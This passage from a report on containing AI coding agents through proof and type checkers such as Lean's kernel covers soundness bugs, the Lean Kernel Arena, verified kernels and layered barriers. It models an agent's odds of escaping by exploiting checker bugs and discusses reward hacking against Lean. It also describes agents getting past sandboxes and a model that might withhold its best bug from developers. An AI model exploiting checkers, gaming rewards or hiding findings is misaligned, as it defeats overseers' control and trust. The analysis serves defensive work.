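The official kernel, written in C++, and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, both had the same faulty check for propositions. lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its code for such data types is a port of the official kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation". Writing a checker in a different programming language gives little protection if the author copies the algorithm.

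The Collatz proof got past nanoda through a separate bug, and Lean (2026) explains that the official kernel's bug made this combination possible. The official kernel ignored one argument, so the proof's author could fill it with something nanoda would wrongly accept. Greater independence between the programmers would not have helped, because the two mistakes had nothing in common.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 also describes bad inputs that arrive at random, whereas a hostile author chooses the input. If the author can combine bugs as the Collatz proof did, the work of finding them adds up instead of multiplying. For example, if it takes 10 days to find a usable bug in each checker, it takes about 20 days to defeat both. The second checker still doubles the work in this example, and some pairs of bugs will be harder to combine. But users have to keep both programs up to date, according to the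 postmortem that skybrian quotes.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs many proof checkers on the same tests. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Twenty-seven entries accepted none of the invalid proofs, although some of them gave no verdict on many tests. The other nine made 29 mistakes in total, and six of them accepted the same invalid proof.

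If the 29 mistakes had fallen at random among the 97 proofs, the chance of six landing on any one proof would have been less than 1 in 1,000. Some proofs are harder to judge correctly, and different programmers tend to fail on the same ones. Judging by their names, the six entries also seem to include two pairs of related programs, so there may be only four separate designs.

The 36 entries are not 36 independent checks. Several are versions of one program for different languages or machines. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an earlier entry that its author made by modifying nanoda. Thirteen of the November entries are written in Rust, so one miscompilation by the Rust compiler could affect many of them. lean4lean runs on the same Lean runtime as the official kernel, so it may also have been exposed to the overflowing counter.

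A perfect score mainly shows that a checker lacks known bugs, because anyone can download most of the tests and correct the checker until it passes. The arena is more useful for finding new bugs. In slides presented in June, Lean (2026) notes that a disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone.

Running a second checker on Lean proofs adds little time. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Nanoda takes 16.0 minutes, so running both takes about 50% longer than running the kernel alone. The fastest checker would add only 63 seconds. Some checkers also reject valid proofs. lean4lean rejected 7 of the 150 valid proofs, including one of the largest, so a user who required proofs to pass it would have lost those results.

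Most of the effort goes into writing the second checker. Lean's kernel is small, and other programs can read the proofs Lean exports. But a second checker for TACIT's programs would have to reimplement Scala's capture checking, along with the type inference and other features it depends on.

### Proving the checker or compiler correct

A correctness proof could rule out whole classes of bugs in advance. But a proof checker can't be used to fully verify itself, because Gödel showed that no consistent system capable of basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Verifying a proof checker therefore requires a stronger theory or an added assumption.

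A proof that a checker is sound may not cover everything the checker depends on. HOL Light, for example, is a proof checker with a very small kernel. In 2006, its creator, John Harrison, proved its logic sound using a translation of the kernel's code. *Metamath Zero* (2019) notes that he did not verify OCaml, the language of the real kernel. OCaml then let programs change a string after creating it. According to *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014), this meant someone could edit a theorem after the kernel had approved it, so that it stated something nobody had proved.

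Candle, a kernel for a version of HOL Light, closes this gap. It is written in CakeML, a language with a precise mathematical definition. Researchers proved that the kernel is sound according to that definition, and a verified compiler translates CakeML into machine code. The table compares Candle with three other projects.

| Project | What the proof covers | What stays outside it |
|---|---|---|
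| Candle | The kernel accepts only statements that follow in a sound logic, and the compiler preserves its behaviour | The added assumption about the logic, the processor and the operating system |
| MetaRocq | A type checker for Rocq's core language follows the rules of that language | An assumption that computations in the core language always finish, and the official kernel that most people use |
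| lean4lean | In 2024, first steps only: a formal account of Lean's type theory and its relation to the checker's functions | The rest of the checker, and Lean's compiler and runtime |
| CompCert | The compiler's optimisation and code generation preserve the meaning of a C program | In 2011, parts of the front end, and the tools that turn assembly code into a finished program |

MetaRocq's type checker is separate from the official Rocq kernel, where Claude Opus 4.6 found its seven proofs of False. lean4lean also shows that writing a checker in a language suited to proofs does not by itself make it verified. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) planned to use the project to justify future changes to Lean's kernel, but lean4lean still had the Collatz bug in July 2026.

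CompCert addresses a different problem, miscompilation. Its proof shows that the machine code will do what the source program means. It doesn't show that the source program is safe, and C doesn't define the behaviour of a program that writes past the end of an array.

In the best-known comparison of CompCert with ordinary compilers, the 2011 Csmith study, Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. They reported more than 325 bugs, and every ordinary compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without any warning. They also found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end, but none in its verified optimisation passes, according to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Random testing can't show that those passes have no bugs, but it found plenty in the equivalent parts of other compilers, so the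 proof seems to have made a real difference.

Verification can also make software slower to build. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes a program that checks rounding errors. CakeML took about 90 minutes to turn the checking functions into a verified program, even with the libraries already compiled. The finished program was very fast, so the delay occurred only when the developers rebuilt it.

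### Flaws outside the proof

lean-zip is a Lean program for compressing and decompressing files. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct without human help, which suggests that verification may soon require much less human effort. One of the main theorems says that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original data back.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a Claude agent attacked lean-zip over a weekend. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't know the program had been verified, which might have discouraged it. The agent ran more than 105 million automated tests and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, and a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime that affected every version of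 Lean up to then.

No theorem covered the archive reader. The compression theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, but an attacker can supply an archive made another way. The runtime flaw is more troubling for containment, because every compiled Lean program depends on the runtime, whatever its author has proved.

A proof can also prove the wrong thing. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, by the security company Symbolic Software, describes three errors in the verification of libcrux, a cryptography library. Two were in the specification, the mathematical description the code is supposed to match. In one of these, decompressing zero gave a nonzero number. The third was a false statement that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in a single bit. Nobody had noticed it because the build system skipped slow proofs by default, although the documentation listed that part as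 fully verified.

Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with CE Labs, the library's developer, so its broader criticisms are best read with some caution. The code gave the right answers in the two cases where the specification was wrong, but if it hadn't, the skipped proofs could not have caught the error. Verification likewise missed Wasmtime's critical Cranelift bug because the model it used was out of date.

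### Smaller languages and interfaces

The calculator from the start of this report doesn't need Haskell. Its developers could write an interpreter for a language that has only whole numbers and a few operations on them. A program in that language couldn't delete a file, because the language would have no way to express that. The developers would have to review a few hundred lines of code instead of a compiler. A visitor could still ask for a number so large that it used up the server's memory, so the interpreter would need a limit on the size of numbers.

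Lean's developers added such a limit in August. The kernel now refuses to compute whole numbers larger than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit. According to Lean (2026), this stops a hostile proof from making the kernel spend unlimited time and memory on an enormous number, and it keeps the kernel's arithmetic within the range where the underlying library has been used most. The limit inconveniences the few people who need larger numbers.

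Other restrictions barely affect honest users. The kernel now rejects some unusual data type definitions that Lean's front end already refused. Lean (2026) notes that this affects only definitions sent directly to the kernel, as in the Collatz case.

Larger cuts noticeably reduce what a kernel can check. One arena entry, a simple kernel called mini, accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, but it gave no verdict on 21 of them. It also gave no verdict on 45 of the 150 valid proofs and couldn't check Mathlib. A missing verdict is acceptable to a user who cares only about safety, but a mathematician who needed one of those 45 proofs would have to use a larger kernel.

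A checker that refuses difficult input can still be unsound. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes an entry that declines anything beyond the part of Lean it supports, and calls the entry "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts. By November, the same version had accepted two invalid proofs. Linux's eBPF verifier also accepts only a restricted kind of program, but its soundness bugs gave attackers control of whole machines.

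For coding agents, it is best to remove language features that the agent can easily do without. The capture-checking leak described on the Scala forum involved functions that take any number of arguments. An agent could pass a list instead, so a subset of Scala without that feature would have avoided the leak without limiting the agent much. Safe mode and TACIT's short library follow the same principle, but the compiler behind them still has to support the rest of Scala. Developers who remove too much may end up with something like pysandbox, which couldn't do useful work.

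### Barriers of different kinds

Two type checkers may misunderstand the same rule in the same way. A type checker and a virtual machine are less likely to share a mistake, because they enforce different rules and usually come from different teams. An agent that finds a gap in capture checking has learned little about how to escape from a virtual machine.

Lean's *Comparator* combines different barriers on a small scale. It needs landrun, a program that restricts what a Linux process can access, and a tool that exports the finished proof for checking elsewhere. Users can add nanoda as a second kernel. The result of rechecking in a separate process is known for five of the eight bugs in the table. The recheck stopped the three that, according to Lean (2026), needed a hostile metaprogram in the kernel's own process.

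The other two bugs could still be exploited after export, because the proof was still invalid and the official kernel accepted it again. Nanoda had neither bug. The separate process and the second kernel therefore made up for each other's weaknesses, until the Collatz proof also exploited the bug in nanoda.

Lean's developers have since made the official kernel also check the rules it generates for a new data type, instead of assuming they are correct. This would catch a rule that does not match its own type, which the exploits of the equality bug relied on. The developers call the check defence in depth because it should never reject a well-formed definition.

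For a coding agent, the barriers might be a type checker, a separate process for the accepted program and a virtual machine around both. The drawbacks are mostly extra time and memory. Programs in separate processes have to send each other messages, which causes a delay that vm2 was designed to avoid. A virtual machine also needs its own operating-system kernel. But developers can add these barriers without rewriting the type checker or finding someone to verify it.

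Barriers in sequence can fail one after another, as the sandbox and then the network controls did in OpenAI's July incident. As with the two Lean checkers, breaking both may take only the sum of the effort needed to break each. One advantage of a sequence is that an agent usually can't try the second barrier until it has broken the first, whereas anyone can download the Lean checker nanoda and practise on it. Each failed attempt also gives the operator a chance to notice, which helps if someone is watching and stops the test. OpenAI's staff did not stop the test in June.

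### Memory protection in hardware

CHERI is a processor design that enforces limits on memory access in hardware. On an ordinary processor, a pointer is a number that gives a location in memory, and a faulty program can use it to reach the wrong place. CHERI replaces pointers with hardware-protected capabilities. Each capability records which part of memory the program may use through it, and the processor stops any access outside that range.

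In spring 2026, researchers had a chance to test CHERI against a serious bug that an AI model had found in the FreeBSD operating system. The bug, a buffer overflow, could let an attacker take over a machine remotely. A researcher at the University of Cambridge studied the public exploits and reproduced their first step on CheriBSD, a version of FreeBSD for CHERI processors. *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* (Davis, 2026) reports that the processor detected the overflow and stopped before any memory was corrupted.

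The attack still crashed the operating system. Davis argues that an unexpected restart is much better than giving an attacker full control, and he rates the remaining problem as high severity instead of critical. He works for a company that develops CHERI, and this was a single bug of a kind CHERI was designed to stop. But the example shows that the protection works without anyone knowing about the bug in advance, because the processor checks every access.

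CHERI requires processors that support it, and developers have to recompile their software for them, sometimes with changes to the source code. It could limit the damage from the buffer overflow in the Lean runtime or from those that Rust's issue 25860 allows. It would not help if Scala's compiler wrongly accepted a function as pure, because that function could leak a secret without making any forbidden memory access.

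## Does language-level containment weaken as agents get better at finding bugs?

ELBA's theorem holds for a model of any ability, provided the host language is sound. But nobody has proved that GHC or the Scala compiler is sound. If the compiler has a soundness bug, containment lasts only until an agent finds and exploits it, and a better agent will probably do so sooner.

A short calculation shows where ability comes in. Let *q* be the probability that the checker has no bug an agent could use to escape. Let *f* be the probability that the agent finds and exploits such a bug if there is one. Containment then holds with probability

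*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *f*).

Suppose *q*, the probability that the checker has no usable bugs, is 30%. Against an agent with a 1% chance of finding a usable bug if one exists, containment holds with a probability of 99.3%. Against an agent with a 90% chance, the same checker holds with a probability of only 37%. Most of the safety in the first case came from the agent's lack of ability, so a clean record with weak agents is little evidence that the checker will contain strong ones. But the probability never falls below *q*, because even a very capable agent can't exploit a checker that has no usable bugs.

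For Lean's official kernel, *f* seems to have risen within months. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to break the kernel in March 2026, but by late August people using newer models had broken it several times. Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), a message to a security mailing list, quotes Leonardo de Moura's reaction to the Collatz bug: "This is going to keep happening." The agent also has the attacker's usual advantage of needing only one usable bug, while defenders must find them all.

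### What defenders can do with the same models

Defenders can run these models too, and some expect to gain more from them than attackers will. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) argues that attackers used to benefit from how much work it took to find bugs. An attacker could spend months of expert work on a single flaw, but no company could do the same for every flaw in a browser. That advantage shrinks if models can find all of them with little work. Mozilla also writes that "the defects are finite", and each repair removes one for good.

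Mozilla reports that it fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox after a search with Opus 4.6 and 271 after a later search with Claude Mythos Preview. It doesn't say whether the two searches took the same effort. The additional fixes are good for users, but they also suggest that the first search left hundreds of bugs that anyone with a stronger model could find. Even if the number of bugs is finite, it can be large, and we can't tell from the latest search how many remain.

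Mozilla also found no bug that was beyond an elite human researcher. This is some evidence against the existence of flaws that only superhuman models can find. However, the results would not include a flaw that neither Mythos Preview nor Mozilla's staff could find.

Wasmtime's developers had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Their AI search in April stopped finding new security bugs after two weeks. On 30 April, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-04-30* (Crichton, 2026) announced a fix for a moderate flaw that could crash the host program. Three weeks later, *Upcoming Security Release for Wasmtime on 2026-05-21* (Hickey, 2026) announced a fix for a more serious one that bypassed a host's restriction on writing to files. The April search had focused on particular parts of the code, so it may have run out of bugs only in those parts. The Bytecode Alliance now plans to search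 continuously, and will require an AI search before any new feature can join Wasmtime's best-supported tier.

Lean's developers have sought help from people with stronger models than their own. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, writes that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI specialised in cybersecurity soon after the Collatz bug. He found several more mistakes, and the developers had fixed them all by 1 August. Within three weeks, Selsam reported the three further bugs that the developers fixed on 21 August. The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, intends to keep working with AI teams that have next-generation models. It now plans six months ahead instead of a year because the field is changing too quickly.

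Models can help developers raise *q* as well as find bugs one at a time. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduced con-leche, a new kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel that would let it accept a proof of False. It assumes that a standard set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover the compiler or runtime. Such a proof removes a whole class of bugs at once, and attackers have no equivalent. But TACIT and ELBA rely on the Scala and Haskell compilers, which are much larger than Lean's kernel and have no comparable proof.

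Defenders also benefit because a contained agent may have to reveal itself. TACIT and ELBA receive every program the agent submits, so an operator can record the rejected ones and look for signs of an attack. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each failure has a 20% chance of alerting an operator who then stops the agent. The agent has a 9% chance of escaping before it is stopped. If a better agent succeeds on 20% of attempts, its chance is 56%. Logging therefore helps most against agents that need many attempts. Someone must still distinguish attacks from the type errors that agents make in normal work, and the logs don't record any practice the agent does on its own copy of the compiler.

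### A simple model of who finds a bug first

The following model is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many usable bugs a real checker has. Suppose there are 20 hidden bugs, any one of which would let an agent escape. The contained agent has a 10% chance of finding each bug before the defenders do, independently of the others. The probability that it finds at least one first is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

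If an agent has a 10% chance of beating the defenders to each of 20 bugs, and the chances are independent, it has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting to at least one first. If its chance per bug is 1%, that falls to about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰).

The agent's chance of finding a given bug before the defenders do depends on how fast each side searches. Suppose the agent finds any given bug at an average rate of *a* per year and the defenders find it at a rate of *d*, both at random times. The agent is first with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*). With *a* = 0.01 and *d* = 0.09, that is 10%. If both sides become ten times faster, it is still 10%, and the agent's chance of eventually finding at least one bug first is still 88%.

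But the races finish much sooner. The table shows the probability that the agent wins at least one race during each year, assuming that the defenders fix every bug as soon as they find it and that no new bugs appear.

| Year | Original speeds | Both sides ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 73% |
| 2 | 16% | 38% |
| 3 | 14% | 16% |
| 4 | 13% | 6% |
| 5 | 12% | 2% |

If agents and defenders improve equally, the first two years become much more dangerous, the third slightly more dangerous, and later years safer. Mozilla could therefore be right about the long run while developers who deploy agents today face a higher risk than before. But if the faster defenders search for two years before any agent runs behind the checker, the agent's chance of ever winning a race falls from 88% to about 28%.

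The model has so far assumed instant repairs, but slow repairs can undo most of the benefit of finding bugs early. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agrees with Mozilla that the technology favours defenders, but only if they can patch the flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Until a user installs the patch, an agent can exploit a bug that the defenders found first, and it may find that bug by studying the public patch. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of finding each bug first and a 5% chance of exploiting each of the others before the patch is installed. Its overall chance of escape is then 71%, up from 18% with instant repairs.

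Repair times vary widely. Lean's developers had a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after the report, while Rust's issue 25860 has been open since 2015. An organisation that uses its own copy of a compiler to contain agents can at least install a patch itself, whereas a browser maker must wait for millions of users to update.

New code adds to the stock of bugs. If programmers add 20 usable bugs every year and the agent has a 1% chance of finding each one first, it has an 18% chance of escape every year and a 63% chance over five years. New code introduced Wasmtime's critical Cranelift bug. Mozilla warns in a footnote that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, and that its bugs could become harder to find at least as fast as models improve. Scala's capture checking is also still changing, so TACIT's developers can't assume that the stock of bugs is fixed.

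Defenders are worst off when the agent is stronger than any model they have. Suppose their tools cannot find 2 of the 20 bugs, however long they search. If the agent has a 50% chance of finding each of those two, it has a 75% chance of finding at least one. The difference between 22 and 271 Firefox fixes suggests that successive models can differ enough for this to matter.

Outside defenders are in that position whenever an AI company starts using a new model internally. They can still find many bugs with public models, as Trail of Bits did with GPT-5.6, but the three Lean bugs of 21 August were found with models that only OpenAI had. The company can have the new model search the checker for bugs before relying on it to contain agents. This closes the gap in ability if the model reports everything it finds. But a model that intended to escape could withhold its best bug, and its developers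 might not be able to tell whether it had withheld one or failed to find one.

### A wager on flawed Lean proofs

In September 2026, two formal-methods practitioners, Max and Thomas, publicly bet $256 about proofs that fool Lean. The loser will pay the winner's chosen charity. Max has also worked in applied security, and Thomas writes and reviews Lean metaprograms for the Mathlib Initiative.

Max wins if someone posts a flawed AI-generated Lean proof within a year and it survives expert scrutiny for at least 48 hours. At least two experienced Lean programmers must spend time discussing it on the Lean community's forum, perhaps because it appears to settle an important problem. The proof must pass comparator, and the flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle misstatement of the theorem. Kumar's Collatz proof would probably not have counted, because reviewers could easily see the cheat.

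Max expects to win because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to train models on theorem proving, and because reinforcement learning often produces models that cheat. He thinks the cheating will become subtle enough to get past a first expert review. He has also learned from his experience in security to expect attacks that break assumptions nobody had questioned, such as Rowhammer, which corrupts data by exploiting the physics of memory chips.

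Thomas agrees with much of this. He expects people to find more soundness bugs in Lean and AI models to exploit them, but he is betting that experts would notice in time. They can inspect a Lean proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel may fail another check, as the faulty definition in the Collatz proof does in Lean's front end. They can also examine an exported proof as plain data, without running any of its author's code. Code that tampers with Lean's workings usually has to call a few distinctive functions, which a reviewer can search for.

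He worries most about small tricks inside enormous proofs and admits he gave less thought to misstated theorems. Both concerns are realistic, and 48 hours is not long for work on the scale of recent proofs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, describes Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The post's author had to borrow a 96-core machine just to compile it. In Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the statement of the theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, the author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, some of the most complicated objects in the classification.

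No proof that meets the terms seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and the bet has about nine months left. Three recent cases come close to its subject without settling it:

- Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0. He used this to write a statement that the primes 3 and 3 satisfy for every even number from 6 upwards. All six kernel checks on the public comparator site accepted his proof. The kernels were right to accept it, because it does prove the statement he wrote. He disclosed the trick himself, so nobody had to discover it.
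- Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the company's written proof. This casts doubt on what the Lean proof says about the written argument. It doesn't make the Lean proof invalid.
- Xena reports that 290 of the theorems OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

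Thomas could win even if Lean failed to resist attack. Max can collect only if someone discovers the flaw, so Thomas would win if a false proof fooled everyone for the whole year. He could also win after a model broke the kernel, if experts noticed within two days. Noticing the break that late would usually be too late for containment, because TACIT and ELBA run a program as soon as the checker accepts it. The two men agree on the question that matters most for containment, which is whether models will keep finding ways past the checker.

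### Does training against a checker teach a model to exploit it?

Max's case depends on reward hacking, in which a proof that exploits a flaw in Lean receives the same reward as a valid one. Training can only strengthen behaviour that the model has already produced, so the model must first exploit the flaw by chance. Even a very rare accident becomes likely with enough attempts. If one attempt in 10 million happens to exploit a flaw, a training run of 100 million attempts will include about 10 exploits.

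Difficult problems increase the pressure on a model to exploit its checker. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve honestly, a proof that exploits the checker may be the only attempt that training rewards.

The best evidence that this happens comes from failures around a checker or sandbox. Meituan's model learned to change what Lean had to check, and OpenAI's training rewarded an agent for probing a package service. Neither case shows a model learning to exploit a soundness bug in a kernel. In December 2025, Rute warned that AIs rarely exploited Lean's quirks but could start doing so more often. Kernel bugs are harder to find by chance than missing checks in a training system, so models will probably learn to exploit the missing checks first.

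There is even less evidence about checkers that contain coding agents. TACIT and ELBA tested models that other organisations had already trained, so their results can't show what would happen if a company trained an agent inside such a system. The incentive would be similar, though. Suppose a programming task requires a file that the agent's types don't let it access. If the reward depends only on finishing the task, the agent can earn it by getting past the type checker to the file, but not by stopping to explain the problem.

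Companies can reduce this pressure by making the reward harder to earn by cheating. Lean 4.35.0 has a command that rechecks a proof with all the kernels that come with Lean, and a company could require every rewarded proof to pass them all. Training would then stop rewarding exploits that work on only one kernel, but it would still reward any that work on all of them, which would be the hardest for the company to notice. Max and Thomas worry more broadly that a model trained to get past both Lean and a company's monitoring systems could probably fool many people as well.

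A company could also include statements it knows to be false among the training problems. No valid proof of them exists, so if the checker accepts a proof of one, the company has found a flaw and can withhold the reward. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be tasks that are impossible to complete within the permitted types, with a reward for agents that report that they are impossible.
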